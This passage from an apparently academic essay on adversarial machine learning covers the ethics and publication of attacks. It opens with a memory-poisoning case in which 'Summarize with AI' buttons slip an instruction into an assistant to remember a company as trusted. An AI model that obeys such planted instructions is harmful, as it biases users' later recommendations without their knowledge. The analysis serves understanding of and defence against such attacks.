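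Ready-made tools may speed up the adoption of an attack. Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open a visitor's AI assistant and ask for a summary. The request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, which could bias the assistant's later recommendations. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests in emails. They came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Microsoft traced the practice to free code and website plugins marketed as ways to become more visible in AI answers.

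Microsoft attributes the rapid spread to these tools. That is likely, since a marketing department can install a plugin without understanding how it works. But Microsoft doesn't compare the companies with others that lacked the tools, and it found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The tools were also marketing products aimed at an assistant's memory, so they are evidence about the effects of packaging an attack for easy use, and only indirect evidence about the effects of releasing academic code.

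The loan spammers may also have borrowed their invisible characters from research, though the only evidence is the timing. There is no public evidence that criminals use synonym programs such as TextFooler, even though anyone can download them. An attack program that needs thousands of queries and produces odd sentences is of little use to a spammer. This supports publishing most research on synonyms and being more careful with simple tricks that work immediately. Lin printed the hidden instructions in full, which was reasonable because they were already public and journals can search for the wording.

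### When evasion protects people

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) reject the assumption behind the discussion so far, that the defender ought to win. They point to a 2019 programme in which the US Defense Department's research agency sought machine learning that nobody could deceive, without saying who might be deceiving it. Their main example is facial recognition software, which can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

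Albert and colleagues also warn that an arms race can end in more intrusive surveillance. If protesters cover their faces, a government may improve its software to recognise partly hidden faces. If protesters get around that too, the government may identify them by how they walk. Similarly, a censor who can't keep up with homophones could instead punish the accounts that use them.

Security measures that stop attackers can also stop investigators. Albert and colleagues point out that extracting information from a lender's model may be one of the few ways to learn whether it discriminates by race. A limit on test messages would stop a spammer from searching for words that help spam get past a filter, but it would also stop a researcher from checking whether a moderation filter treats one group's posts more harshly.

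Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues extend this argument in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023). They call attacks neutral tools and review beneficial uses, such as altering a photograph before posting it so that image generators can't easily manipulate it. They also say that attacks have posed little threat to complex systems outside the laboratory. If so, this weakens their case, because an attack that can't get past a real filter won't protect anybody from a censor. The homophone experiment on Weibo is better evidence for text, since the altered posts stayed up longer on a working site, although it wasn't clear how much the disguise contributed.

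The people moderation protects have a strong reply. Albert and colleagues stress that people often can't opt out of a surveillance system, but people don't agree to have a harasser post compromising pictures of them either. For them, a filter that is easy to fool has failed. The same is true for people who receive disguised insults, or who are recovering from an eating disorder and keep seeing "th!nsp0".

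Leaving all classifiers weak would therefore be a bad way to protect dissidents. It would help harassers on every platform, while a determined government could still hire people to read posts. It makes more sense to ask who will use a defence and for what purpose. Albert and colleagues recommend that companies refuse to strengthen systems for customers who would use them to violate human rights, and that engineers ask how a product will be used before they secure it. They admit that similar voluntary rules have done little to stop the abuse of spyware. A published defence is even harder to control, because a censor can download it without anyone's permission.

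### What a security claim should state

A paper that claims to improve security should give enough detail for readers to judge whether anyone would carry out the attack. The table uses an invented study of loan spam.

| Statement | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| System | Spam filters | One provider's filter, or a model that receives the same information |
| Attacker | A malicious user | A loan fraudster who sends bulk email and can't program |
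| Payoff | The label changes | Replies from borrowers, worth more than the cost of the campaign |
| Access | Black-box | Delivered or blocked, for 200 messages sent to 20 test accounts |
| Easier alternatives | Not mentioned | Writing a new offer, or sending the old one through a trusted marketing service |

Researchers most easily forget that an attacker may have simpler options. In many papers on images, the imagined attacker puts a subtle pattern on a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. They cite as a good example a paper by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who built a filter to resist a trick spammers were already using, misspelling suspicious words.

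If several attacks pass this test, a defender still has to choose which to deal with first. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggests rating each one by the damage it could do, how reliably it works, how easy it is to discover and carry out, and how many people it would affect. It also recommends that researchers consider the effect on civil liberties, so a paper on a stronger filter should discuss what would happen if a censor used it.

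Researchers who publish attacks should state the limits of their evidence alongside their claims. Khan and P state that a language model wrote all 566 of their test items, that they tried no attacks that search for the best wording, and that they can't predict success rates on real messages. They expect only the ranking of attack types and the differences between defences to hold more widely. An operator can use such results to decide what to test next, but not to estimate how many attacks will get through.

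A study that can't meet these standards may still be useful for evaluation, explanation or training. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. The study of film reviews would then not have to invent an attacker, but it would have to show that the errors matter to people who write reviews without trying to fool the classifier.
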